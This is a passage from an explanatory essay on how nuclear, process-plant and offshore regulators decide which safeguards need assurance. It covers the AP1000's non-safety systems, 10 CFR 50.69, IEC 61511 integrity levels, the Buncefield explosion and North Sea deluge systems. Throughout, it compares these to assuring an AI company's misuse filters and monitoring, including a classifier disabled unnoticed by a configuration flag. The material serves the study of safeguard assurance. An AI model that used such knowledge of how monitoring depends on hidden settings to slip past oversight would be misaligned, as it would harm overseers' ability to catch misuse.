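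If the focused result meets both goals, the plant doesn't need its non-safety systems for this purpose. Otherwise, the designer chooses systems to put back into the model until the result meets both. Each of these systems comes under NRC oversight, with a stated "mission" for how reliable and available it has to be. This process applies the zero-credit test to a whole group of safeguards at once.

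The NRC's staff and the industry agreed on the goal of at most one large release in a million years. Crutchfield records that the Commission later stopped work on defining a "large release", and that the staff planned to consider whether they needed another criterion. Reviewers kept using the figure, and it was the goal that the AP1000 had trouble meeting.

### Switches that became a licence condition

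NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* describes two versions of the focused assessment that Westinghouse ran for the AP1000. The first assumed that every non-safety system had failed, and the estimated frequency of large releases was above 1 in a million a year. The second gave credit for one non-safety feature, the manual controls of the diverse actuation system, and the plant met both goals.

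The diverse actuation system is a separate means of starting emergency equipment if the main protection system doesn't. Its manual controls let operators shut down the reactor, open the valves that let cooling water drain in, seal the containment, and turn on igniters that burn off hydrogen before it builds up. These controls probably make so much difference in a passively cooled plant because passive cooling still needs some valves to open, and the main protection system normally sends the signal to open them. A fault in that system could keep many valves shut at once. The manual controls guard against this common-cause failure by sending the signal along a different path.

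NRC put these controls into the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence. Specification 3.3.5 sets out when the controls must work, how often the operator tests them, and how long the operator has to fix them. The legal basis is a rule requiring such a limit for any equipment that operating experience or a risk assessment "has shown to be significant to public health and safety". The controls also went into the programmes for reliability and for inspection before start-up. However, they never became safety-related, and NRC held them to a standard between the full nuclear one and ordinary industrial practice.

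Other non-safety equipment got lighter treatment:

| Equipment | Why NRC wanted control over it | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls of the diverse actuation system | The plant misses the large-release goal without them | Technical specification |
| Automatic functions of the same system | Doubt about software, shutdown breakers and water-flow calculations; rule on failed shutdowns | Availability control |
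| Water injection by the normal heat-removal system, with on-site power | Doubt about valves and long-term cooling | Availability control |
| Hydrogen igniters | Doubt about burning hydrogen; containment goal | Availability control |
| Small diesel generators, a water pump and fans | Support for the passive systems after 72 hours | Availability control |
| Insulation around the reactor vessel | Helps to keep a molten core inside the vessel | Reliability programme |

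Much like a technical specification, an availability control sets tests and repair deadlines, but it does not require an operator who misses a deadline to shut the plant down.

The AP1000 met its goals once the switches were in the model, but Westinghouse added more equipment because it was unsure of some of the model's inputs (see the rows that mention doubt). The Standard Review Plan now tells reviewers to look for such additions or for a good reason to omit them. Similarly, most of the residual risk from the weapons filter in the invented example came from the chance that the evidence for the filter was wrong. In some cases no non-safety system could make up for a particular doubt, so Westinghouse put extra controls on equipment that helps in other accidents. This lowers total risk but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in that part of the estimate.

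The focused assessment also has a gap, which NRC knew about. It assumes that accidents start as often as in the full model, so it still gives credit to non-safety systems that prevent them from starting. Westinghouse checked these systems separately. For accidents that start while the reactor is at power, it found that only the ordinary steam and feedwater equipment mattered. Faults in this equipment led to 1.4% of core damage and 7.5% of large releases. NRC accepted better-designed equipment in place of extra controls, because this equipment runs all the time and the controls are for equipment that stands idle. The 2014 review plan counts an initiating event as significant if it contributes at least 10% of core damage from internal causes. An event like this one would fall well short, and its larger share of releases would not count.

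For accidents that start during shutdown, Westinghouse found that several other non-safety systems mattered, including off-site power and the cooling-water systems. The availability controls on these two apply only when the reactor is shut down with less coolant than usual, because that is when the plant needs them most. NRC guidance describes similar reasoning by some inspectors at existing plants, who chose to inspect non-safety cooling systems during outages, when the safety-related ones were unavailable and the plant's risk was higher.

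This information is public, so an inspector can look up what has to work without redoing the risk assessment. The federal rule that certifies the AP1000, as reproduced by FindLaw, adopts the availability controls by reference under the name "investment protection". V.C. Summer Nuclear Station's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two planned AP1000 units, lists them in a table.

### Marginal one at a time

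*PRA Results and Insights*, in a later edition of the AP1000 design document, estimates the frequency of core damage at 2.41 in 10 million per year and of large releases at 1.95 in 100 million per year. These figures cover only accidents that start inside the plant while it is at power, and they exclude fires and floods. It also finds that the non-safety systems are "only marginally important" to core damage.

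With five standby non-safety systems out of action together, the estimated chance of core damage rises to 7.4 in a million, 31 times the original figure. This is still about a thirteenth of the NRC's limit, so the plant doesn't need the five systems to meet the core damage goal. But an increase that large makes it hard to call the systems marginal as a group. They look marginal because the analysts tested the loss of each one separately, with the others still available.

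(These figures come from a sensitivity study and not from the focused assessment, which also covered large releases and accidents during shutdown.)

NRC staff found the same effect when they looked for ways to monitor new reactors. Their *MSPI for New Reactors* (2016) reports that none of the AP1000 functions under this policy was risk-significant enough to give a sensitive performance indicator. Yet without one of these functions, the manual controls, the plant misses a safety goal in the focused assessment.

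The Commission had argued from the start about which model to use. It approved the policy unanimously in June 1994, but Hoyle (1994), the acting secretary, recorded that the Chairman wanted plants to use the complete risk assessment instead of the focused one, to judge the relative importance of everything together. The complete model is better for ranking equipment but less useful for deciding which backups to control, because the backups seem less important when analysts trust the passive systems more. Doubt about the passive systems was the reason for the policy. The focused assessment at least shows what happens if the backups are gone, but it also relies on the assumed reliability of the passive systems, which is why the extra equipment in the table was a good idea.

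### Raising some requirements and lowering others

For reactors in general, NRC went further in 2004 with a rule known as 10 CFR 50.69. It lets an owner re-sort equipment by how much its function matters. eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* defines a function as significant if its loss or degradation could seriously harm defence in depth (having several layers of protection), safety margins or risk. Sorting by both the old label and the new test gives four categories, which NRC calls risk-informed safety classes, or RISC:

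| | Significant function | Function of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: keeps its special treatment | RISC-3: may lose much of it |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: gains new duties | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice |

The savings come from RISC-3, the category for safety-related equipment that has little effect on safety. For this equipment, the plant owner can drop the formal quality assurance programme, the qualification of electrical equipment for accident conditions, and many of the prescribed tests. The owner must still have "reasonable confidence" that the equipment would work in a design-basis accident, inspect and test it periodically, and correct any problems.

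For the two significant categories, the owner must check that the treatment of each item supports the "key assumptions" about its performance used in the sorting process. If one assumption is that a pump starts 999 times in 1,000, the owner has to maintain and test the pump in a way that makes this believable. The owner must also monitor the pump's performance and report any condition that would have stopped it from performing a significant function, even if nobody needed the pump at the time. At a nuclear plant, a fault like Anthropic's misplaced traffic flag would have been reportable.

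In practice the rule is better at lowering requirements than at raising them. It is voluntary, and an owner who applies it must categorise whole systems but not the whole plant. An owner looking for savings would naturally start with systems full of expensive safety-related parts. EPRI proposed a new method for pipes and other pressure-retaining parts, which it sent to NRC for approval in August 2023. The method would cover the entire plant and identify every RISC-2 component, which EPRI noted the existing process does not require.

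The NRC has since included the intermediate standard in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules. Its definitions in the eCFR include equipment that is "non-safety-related but safety-significant" and can receive special treatment.

### Where the cut-offs fall

The usual method for deciding what counts as significant is in NEI 00-04, a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. It uses two of the importance measures from the invented example. The cut-offs usually quoted from it are a Fussell–Vesely importance above 0.005 or a risk achievement worth above 2. For a common-cause failure of several similar components, the risk achievement worth cut-off is 20.

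A component is a candidate for the significant categories if making it perfectly reliable would remove more than half a per cent of the risk, or if losing it would more than double the risk. The second cut-off is higher for common causes, presumably because losing a whole set of valves nearly always does more damage than losing one. A common cause that would multiply the risk by 15 does not pass it, though it may pass the half-per-cent cut-off.

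Westinghouse listed only six events for which perfect performance would cut the AP1000's core damage frequency by a factor of 1.05 or more, which corresponds to a Fussell–Vesely importance of nearly 0.05. The guide's cut-off of half a per cent (0.005) is about ten times lower, so it would also include less important items.

Analysts start with the scores, then change uncertain inputs, such as the rates of human error and common-cause failure, to see whether any equipment's score crosses a cut-off. They also raise the failure rates of all the equipment in line for lighter treatment together, so that the owner can show, as the rule requires, that any increase in core damage and large early releases would be small. A panel then makes the decision. Its members must know the plant and must collectively have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, operations, design engineering and system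 engineering.

Raising all the failure rates together addresses a weakness of the scores, which consider one component at a time. Suppose an accident happens only if three components fail independently, and lighter treatment makes each of them fail three times as often. Raising one component's failure rate makes the accident three times as likely, but raising all three makes it 27 times as likely.

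### What the model leaves out

Risks that are not in the model are harder to deal with. The rule requires, at minimum, a risk assessment of accidents that start inside the plant at full power. A pump that matters only in a fire will have no calculated importance until someone models fires.

Adding the missing risk can also push other equipment below the cut-off, because new risk from any source lowers a risk achievement worth, as it did for the filter in the invented example. If losing a pump would raise the risk from 1 to 3 in a million a year, its score is 3. If analysts then add fires that contribute another 2 in a million whether or not the pump works, the score falls to 5 divided by 3, or about 1.7, which is under the cut-off of 2. Because the score is a ratio, a score of 2 also represents a different amount of added risk at each plant. At the AP1000, losing a component with that score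 would add about 2.4 core damage accidents in 10 million years. At a plant with a hundred times the risk, which is how Westinghouse describes typical existing plants, it would add about 2.4 in 100,000 years.

NRC first relies on procedural requirements. Outside reviewers must check the risk assessment, and the owner must consider accident causes and operating states that the assessment doesn't model, susceptibility to common-cause failures, and known ways in which equipment deteriorates. These requirements are sensible, but they depend on people identifying the relevant risks.

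The better protection is that NRC does not let the numbers decide alone. Its 1995 policy was to use risk assessment in a way that complements its fixed rules and supports defence in depth. The AP1000 shows why this matters. Its estimated core damage frequency, 2.41 in 10 million, is already below the limit for large releases. On these figures, the plant would meet the large-release goal with no containment building at all, even if every damaged core released its contents. Nobody would build it that way, because the figures could be wrong. NRC has a separate goal that the containment should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents, and the design document's figures imply about 1 in 12. (In the AP1000 review, the staff used this goal as a rough check on the balance between preventing accidents and containing them, and did not use it to set availability controls.)

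Safety margins serve a similar purpose for individual parts. An owner who relaxes the treatment of a valve must have reasonable confidence that sufficient margins remain, regardless of how important the valve is in the risk model.

Common-cause failures are still the most worrying. The analysts did consider them, and they account for five of the six events on Westinghouse's list, but a change in treatment can create new ones. If an owner starts buying a dozen kinds of cheaper part from one supplier, a mistake at that supplier could affect systems that the model treats as independent. To guard against this, the rule requires the owner to review plant and industry experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and to act if the RISC-3 equipment starts to fail about as often as the sensitivity study assumed.

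Feedback is slow for equipment that seldom fails. Suppose a plant has ten valves of one kind, each is tested four times a year, and the expected failure rate is 1 in 1,000 tests. The plant will have a failure about once in 25 years. If the valves become three times worse, it will have one about every eight years, and several reviews could pass before anybody noticed. Across a hundred plants with the same valves, failures would rise from about 4 a year to 12, a change that is much easier to spot. Pooling records across plants therefore helps with common valves, but it helps less with the AP1000's explosive-opened valves, which figure in three of the six events on the list and which only a handful of reactors have.

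## Process plants where more claimed protection demands more proof

Refineries, chemical works and fuel depots use a finer scale than NRC's intermediate standard. The more a plant's owner claims a safeguard reduces the estimated risk, the more the owner has to prove about it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two standards behind this scale. IEC 61508 sets out general principles for electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511, which dates from 2003, applies them to process plants. Both deal mainly with automatic trips, which have a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a logic unit that determines the response, and a valve or similar device that carries it out.

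### Counting the layers

To find out how good a trip must be, engineers often use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. A team picks one accident, such as a petrol tank overflowing, estimates how often something could start it, and then credits each safeguard that could stop it. Detailed instructions for fuel tanks appear in the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which British regulators, companies and trade unions wrote together. In simplified notation, the calculation is

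$$f = \sum_i f_i \times P_{\text{conditions}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \cdots \times P_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $f$ is the expected frequency of the harm, and $f_i$ is how often a particular starting fault occurs. Each PFD is a layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. $P_{\text{conditions}}$ is the chance that circumstances allow the fault to cause an overflow, since a broken gauge cannot cause one if nobody is filling the tank. $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the chance that an overflow hurts somebody, which depends on the wind, whether the vapour ignites and who is nearby.

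The invented AI company multiplied its safeguards in the same way, and LOPA has the same weakness if the safeguards fail together. LOPA therefore has strict rules about what counts as a layer. A layer must be able to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time to stop the accident by itself. An alarm alone does not qualify, because somebody has to hear it and close a valve. The layer must also be independent of the starting fault and of every other layer. In the simplest version of the method, two layers that share a sensor, an operator or a valve count as one. The owner must also be able to check that the layer works as well as the analysis assumed for as long as the plant runs.

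### What an integrity level requires

Once the team has credited the other layers, there is usually still a gap between the estimated frequency and the target. The trip has to fill it. IEC 61511 sorts trips into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a trip that the plant needs no more than about once a year, they are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip cuts the risk | Hardware faults that each part of the trip must normally survive |
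|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 0 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 0 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 |

The last column gives a design constraint from the 2016 edition. An owner cannot normally reach level 3 with a single sensor, however good its failure data, because the trip must keep working after a sensor fails. This requirement gives some protection if the failure data are wrong. The 2016 edition also covers measures against common-cause failures and controls on how engineers write, verify and change the trip's software (IEC, 2016).

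A level applies to the complete trip. Suppose the sensor, the logic unit and the valve each fail 1 time in 200, which is good enough for level 2. The trip needs all three, so it fails about 3 times in 200, which is only level 1. The owner can learn little about the valve from a manufacturer's certificate that the sensor is suitable for level 2.

The figure also depends on testing. A trip may sit idle for years, and a fault that appears in the meantime stays hidden until somebody tests the trip or needs it. If hidden faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test the trip at intervals of $T$, a fault lies undiscovered for half an interval on average, so

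$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A trip that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years has a failure probability of 1 in 100 if technicians test it every year, which puts it on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Testing the same hardware every three months lowers the probability to 1 in 400, and testing it every five years raises it to 1 in 20. An owner who claims the 1 in 400 figure is therefore committing to test the trip every three months for the life of the plant.

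That formula assumes a test finds every fault. If the yearly test misses one kind of fault in ten, and nobody overhauls the trip for 20 years, the missed faults add about 2 in 100 to the failure probability, which is more than all the faults the test can find contribute.

The Health and Safety Executive also expects written procedures that allow for human error during testing and maintenance, and proof that everyone with a role is competent to perform it. The owner has to record each time the plant needed the trip, how the trip performed, and every fault found in testing. If this record does not match the design figure, the owner should change the test interval.

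Each trip also needs at least one functional safety assessment, usually before it enters service. This is an independent check that the trip does what the risk analysis requires and reaches its level. The assessment team must include at least one competent person from outside the project's design team, and must repeat the assessment after a modification or a failure. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the level rises, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4.

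### The limit on ordinary controls

Every process plant also has an ordinary control system, which keeps levels, temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. Even if it is very reliable, IEC 61511 allows the owner to claim that it cuts the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most as a protection layer, unless the owner builds and manages it to that safety standard. The same limit applies to an operator's response to an alarm that comes through the control system.

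A matching limit applies when the control system itself starts the accident. The analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The Health and Safety Executive explains that this holds even if the plant's own history looks better.

A good record is ignored because staff may make small changes to an ordinary control system without the review that a safety system would get. A record from before the latest change might be poor evidence about the system running now. For example, Anthropic's traffic flag was an ordinary setting, and nobody noticed its effect on the classifiers for eleven months.

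The factor of ten is therefore the most an owner may claim without the extra work, however well the control system actually performs. The system may perform worse than this, so the owner has to justify even a factor of ten. This ties credit directly to assurance, because an owner who wants credit for a factor of 100 has to do the design work, testing and independent assessment required for that claim.

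If the invented AI company had built its filter as ordinary software and a regulator applied the same ceiling, the filter would count as failing 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The estimated risk would rise tenfold, to the most that the company will accept, leaving no margin even though the filter had not changed.

### A tank and its gauge

Suppose that about once in 10 years, something goes wrong while staff are filling a petrol tank, and the tank will overflow unless a safeguard prevents it. This rate is plausible. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) quotes an American operator's figures of one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a tank filled every day would overflow about every nine years, and these were actual overflows that happened despite whatever protection the sites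 had.

The owner wants no more than 2 overflows in 100,000 years. The safeguards together must then cut the frequency by a factor of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.00002} = 5{,}000$$

The analysts assume that the operator fails to respond in time to a high-level alarm 1 time in 10. This accounts for a factor of ten and leaves a factor of 500 for the automatic trip, which must fail no more than 1 time in 500, and that requirement puts it in level 2.

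Someone then checks the wiring and finds that the alarm uses the same gauge that the operator relies on to fill the tank. If that gauge sticks, which is the fault most likely to start an overflow, the alarm will not sound. The operator's response therefore gets no credit for this fault, and if this fault accounts for nearly all of the once-in-10-years figure, the trip has to supply the full factor of 5,000.

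| | Alarm with its own gauge | Alarm on the gauge that sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that would overfill the tank | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Credit for the operator's response | 10 | none |
| Factor left for the trip | 500 | 5,000 |
| Permitted failure rate of the trip | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Level | 2 | 3 |

If nobody had noticed, the owner would have installed a level 2 trip and reported that the tank met its target. The tank's true overflow rate would have been 2 in 10,000 years, ten times the target.

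The owner could build a level 3 trip, with its duplicate parts and stricter assessment, but fitting a separate gauge for the alarm would probably be cheaper and would avoid relying on one system for everything. The Investigation Board notes that the British chemical and petrochemical industries generally prefer not to depend on trips alone, and specify most of them at level 1 or 2.

The zero-credit test gives the same answer. With the separate gauge but no trip, the tank would overflow once in 100 years, which is 500 times the target frequency. This ratio is the trip's risk achievement worth for this accident. The integrity levels are therefore in effect bands of risk achievement worth, each ten times higher than the one below and with stricter requirements. Nuclear plants that use the guide described earlier apply one cut-off to a component's effect on the risk of the whole plant. An integrity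 level is instead based on one accident at a time, which makes the requirement easier to trace to a particular assumption.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. Staff followed the level on a gauge, which also fed three alarms. An independent switch at the top of the tank was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically if the petrol rose too far. The COMAH Competent Authority published *Buncefield*, its account of why the switch failed, after the criminal trials had ended.

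At 3.05 am the gauge stuck. The screen kept showing a safe level, so none of the three alarms could sound, and staff usually filled tanks until an alarm sounded. The independent switch did not work either, and about two and a half hours later petrol began to pour from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the explosion, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across in the still air. When somebody raised the fire alarm at 6.01, a firefighting pump started and probably produced the spark that ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

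The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they recorded only some of the faults. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, visited several times to repair it but never properly identified the cause.

The switch had a simpler problem with its test lever. Lifting the lever set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full. The same model could also warn of a low level, and technicians tested it for that use by pushing the lever down. But pushing the lever down on a high-level switch disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in the middle between tests.

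TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, did not explain this to Motherwell or to the depot. Motherwell installed the switch in July 2004 without the padlock, which its staff seem to have thought only prevented tampering. Without the padlock, someone could leave the lever down after a test, or it could fall, and the switch would then not work even though it had just passed.

Staff at the depot had run tanks without working switches before. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the replacement switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the faults in the gauge and the switch each made the other device more important, but management never looked at the two together.

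The gauge and the switch were separate pieces of equipment, so a LOPA team might well have counted the switch as an independent layer. But both depended on the same contractor and on depot staff who did not follow up faults. A team applying LOPA's simple rule about shared sensors, operators and valves might have missed this common cause.

### The requirements that followed

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called for every similar depot to have an automatic overfill prevention system that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. Each site would use a common method to work out the integrity level it needed, build and maintain the system to IEC 61511, and test every part of it often enough to keep it at that level. The Board insisted on automation because an operator who is distracted enough to miss the gauge may also miss the final alarm.

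In 2009 the Health and Safety Executive turned this into a requirement of at least level 1 for large petrol tanks, or higher if the risk assessment showed it was needed. It also required the receiving depot to be able to stop the flow itself. At Buncefield the staff could not directly shut two of the three pipelines, and the emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected.

On paper, though, Tank 912 already had an automatic and independent system to prevent overfilling. It lacked the work needed to keep such a system running. The duty to build, test and maintain the equipment to the standard is therefore the more important part of the new requirements. The Board also told depots that already had automatic systems to reassess them.

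The Board also wanted better sensors. The only way to fully test a switch like the one on Tank 912 is to raise the liquid to the danger level. Operators are often reluctant to do this because it could cause an overflow. The Board suggested sensors that continuously check themselves for faults, or a small external tank to catch the overspill so that technicians could test the sensor with real liquid.

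### Whether an integrity level would have caught the padlock

The calculation behind a level would probably have missed it, because engineers add up the failure rates of components and no component of the switch was broken. If technicians leave a trip disabled after 1 test in 20, it is out of action about 5% of the time, however often they test it. A trip with a calculated failure probability of 1 in 500 would then fail about 1 time in 20 when needed.

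The requirements that accompany the number were more likely to reveal the problem. IEC 61511 had already been published when Motherwell fitted the switch. If the replacement had been reviewed as a change to safety equipment, someone might have asked how the new lever worked. An independent assessor might have asked what state the switch was in after a test. Even so, an assessor who relied on TAV's documents could have missed the padlock, because they did not make its purpose clear.

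In *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident*, Elliott (2016) writes the missing instruction as a constraint that technicians must replace the padlock after each test. He gives the reason beside it, so technicians can see that the padlock keeps the switch working. TAV later found a more dependable solution, a pin that stops the lever from going below the middle position.

LOPA would have been more useful for the alarms. All three depended on the gauge that stuck, so under the rule in the tank example they would have received no credit for that fault. A careful team would also have asked how often the gauge failed. It failed 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year. If only one of those 50 faults would have led to an overflow, the tank would have needed its safeguards once a year, ten times as often as in the example.

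But the depot already had good rules that nobody followed. Its safety report promised a formal review whenever staff replaced critical equipment, but the switch was replaced without one. The company's manual required a list of safety-critical parts, but the list was inaccurate. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the accident might well not have happened if the depot had followed the manual. There is little reason to think that the same management would have followed one more standard.

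### How a level becomes a paper target

An owner who knows which level of trip they can afford can work backwards to assumptions that justify it. In the tank example with a separate alarm gauge, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If the analyst adds petrol detectors around the tank and claims another factor of ten for them in one more spreadsheet cell, the trip needs a factor of only 50, so the requirement drops from level 2 to level 1. The Health and Safety Executive gives reasons to doubt such a claim. Detectors have a poor history because they depend on good positioning and maintenance, and in still air a cloud can remain explosive for some time after the flow stops.

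Honest analysts can also reach the wrong level. The Health and Safety Executive's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found that analysts in a sample of fuel tank studies had not identified all the events that could start an overflow, so they may have underestimated how often the tanks would need their safeguards. Manufacturers' failure data can also be too optimistic, because they may come from cleaner and calmer conditions than those on top of a fuel tank.

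The target depends on how much harm people expect an accident to do. Before Buncefield, most analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a fire and perhaps one death on the site. In the risk table that British regulators now suggest, an accident that kills one person is broadly acceptable if its frequency is below 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills between 11 and 50 people, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, a hundredfold difference that corresponds to two integrity levels. Even a perfectly executed study in 2004 could therefore have specified a trip two levels too low, because nobody expected an explosion as large as the one at Buncefield.

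A site relying only on its own record is slow to correct such mistakes, as with the nuclear valves that seldom fail. At four tests a year, 500 tests of the trip in the example would take 125 years. The owner therefore also needs evidence that staff are doing the work on which the figure depends. Testing also has more general statistical limits, which matter even more for AI.

Audits are supposed to provide that evidence, but the auditors at Buncefield concentrated on whether a management system existed and did not check whether anyone used it or whether it worked. The 2009 guidance requires more specific questions about each protection layer, including how its performance could get worse and what check would reveal this. An auditor who knew how the lever on Tank 912's switch worked could have checked it just by looking for the padlock.

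## Offshore installations and the record of safety-critical equipment

The company manual at Buncefield called for a list of safety-critical parts, but the list was inaccurate. For an oil or gas platform in British waters, the law requires the operator to write an equivalent list before completing the design, ask an independent expert to comment on it, and keep a note of any objection.

Britain adopted this regime after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Before that, the government appointed outside bodies to certify that each installation was fit for use. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017), a paper from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a floating rig that, despite this certification system, was operating without the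 equipment meant to detect cracks in its critical members, because the operator did not understand why it mattered. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha, each operator had to argue in a safety case that its installation was safe. After a transition period, no installation could operate until the regulator had accepted its case.

### What the law counts as critical

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They define "safety and environmental-critical elements" as parts of an installation or its plant, including computer programs, whose failure "could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident", or that have "a purpose" of preventing a major accident or limiting its effect. Major accidents include fires, explosions and losses of well control that kill or seriously injure someone on board,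 or could easily have done so.

A pipe full of high-pressure gas meets the first test, and a deluge system, which sprays water over burning equipment, meets the second. An emergency shutdown valve meets both because it holds the gas in and must close when something goes wrong.

A British offshore operator identifies critical elements by asking what a component is for and what its failure could do. Neither test mentions probability, whereas the test in the American nuclear guide is how much of the total risk depends on the component. A platform with three separate ways of fighting a fire therefore has three critical elements, even if losing any one of them would hardly change the risk estimate. The discovery of a new risk elsewhere also cannot take a deluge system off the list, though it can push a nuclear pump below the cut-off.

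The invented AI company's filter would clearly be critical under this definition. So would the refusal training that the company left out of its estimate, since the training is partly meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic's traffic flag had no protective purpose, so only the first test could have identified it as critical, and only if somebody had realised what the flag switched off.

The definition has two drawbacks. It covers equipment and software but not people, so the company's human reviewers would not be on the list. An offshore safety case must, however, deal separately with how the operator manages its staff and contractors. The definition also doesn't rank the elements on the list, so it doesn't help decide which to repair first.

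### The record of one deluge system

Suppose a deluge system protects a separator, a pressurised vessel that separates oil, gas and water. In the safety case, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and chosen suitable measures against each. One such hazard is a gas leak that ignites beside the separator and heats it until it bursts. According to HSE's *Water deluge systems*, the main protection against this is to vent the gas quickly and shield or spray the vessel in the meantime. The deluge system therefore goes into the register of critical elements.

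The operator then writes a performance standard, which sets out what the system has to achieve. Offshore engineers commonly use five headings. The entries below are invented:

| Heading | Question | Entry for the deluge system |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What must it do? | Spray 10 litres a minute on each square metre of the separator within 30 seconds of a confirmed fire |
| Availability | How much of the time must it be ready? | 99% of the time that the separator holds gas |
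| Reliability | How often may it fail when needed? | No more than 1 time in 50 |
| Survivability | What must it withstand? | The initial explosion, then an hour of fire |
| Interactions | What else has to work? | Fire detectors, fire pumps and the pumps' power supply |

Survivability matters because a system that passes every test is useless if the explosion tears off its pipes. The interactions row can reveal common-cause failures. If the standard for the fire hoses lists the same pumps, a reader who compares the two standards can see that one broken pump may disable both systems. At Anthropic, a similar entry for monitoring would have shown that monitoring depended on the classifiers' alerts.

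Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* uses "assurance" more narrowly than usual, to mean the operator's own checks, in which technicians test the system against the standard. An independent verifier then examines the equipment, the documents and the work in progress, and reports what needs fixing. The operator must take appropriate action and record it.

The verifier may not examine anything they have been responsible for, but the operator appoints them. HSE's guidance on the previous rules, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, notes that the legal duties under those rules fell on the operator, not the verifier. Potter and Holroyd count four main verification firms, all of which had been certifying authorities under the old certification system.

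Suppose the verifier thinks the planned test is too weak, because it measures the water entering the pipes and would not reveal blocked nozzles. The operator may disagree, but it must record the reservation. When it submits the safety case, it must also state, after considering the verifier's reports and reservations, that its list of critical elements and its maintenance scheme are suitable. An operator that overrules the verifier therefore leaves a record of it. Potter and Holroyd add that a formal letter of reservation could count as a significant change, in which case the operator would have to send the safety case back to the regulator.

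If the deluge system fails a test, the operator can repair it and test it again. If the parts will take weeks to arrive, the operator might lower the pressure in the separator or shut the separator down. If an operator's activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the 2015 regulations require the operator to take suitable measures, including suspending the activity if necessary, and to tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking them.

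Years later, the operator may want to connect a well with much higher pressure, which could feed a bigger fire than the deluge system can handle. If this is a material change, the operator must ask the verifier for comments and normally send the regulator a marked-up safety case at least three months ahead. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Even without such a change, the operator must thoroughly review the safety case at least every five years.

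The operator must also by law follow the safety procedures in its current safety case, and can be prosecuted if it does not. If the regulator directs the operator to revise the safety case and then rejects the revision, the regulator can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. The safety case is therefore closer to the AP1000's technical specifications than to a Risk Report.

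### A deluge system on the Dunbar platform

The process can break down between the test and the repair. Energy Voice (2023), a trade news site, obtained 28 letters that HSE had sent to North Sea companies. One concerned TotalEnergies' Dunbar platform, where a deluge system had failed its test. Staff put it back into service without retesting the water flow. For eight months they repeatedly confirmed that debris was stuck in the nozzles, but nobody raised a risk assessment or a repair order. They postponed the retest at least twice for lack of equipment and people. TotalEnergies replied that it had since closed almost 70% of the actions from the inspection.

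Independent verifiers cannot fix this by themselves. HSE found that, after 12 months, Perenco still had not carried out a dozen of its verifiers' recommendations for its gas platform INDE 23C. Perenco said that it checks such findings against its own assessments and addresses them.

Even a test that leads to an immediate repair can give a false impression. In 2024, Energy Voice reported that industry figures wanted operators to stop "fail fix" testing of deluge systems, in which a crew finds a fault, fixes it and carries on. One of the critics, Ian Garden, runs Rig Deluge, so he may have a commercial interest. Suppose a system fails three of its ten yearly tests and the crew clears the nozzles each time. If the operator records only the condition after each repair, the record contains ten passes. But by the formula given earlier for hidden faults in a trip, the system was out of action about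 15% of the time, more than seven times the failure rate that the invented standard allows. To find this out, the operator has to record the system's condition before and after any repair.

HSE's information sheet on deluge systems describes a milder version of the same problem. Operators were generally doing the tests, but some did not record flow measurements effectively or analyse the data. In a later alert, *High Value Learning*, Step Change in Safety asks companies whether they review trends in blocked nozzles over several years, and whether their verifiers look for the corrosion and marine growth that block the pipes.

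### Key Programme 3

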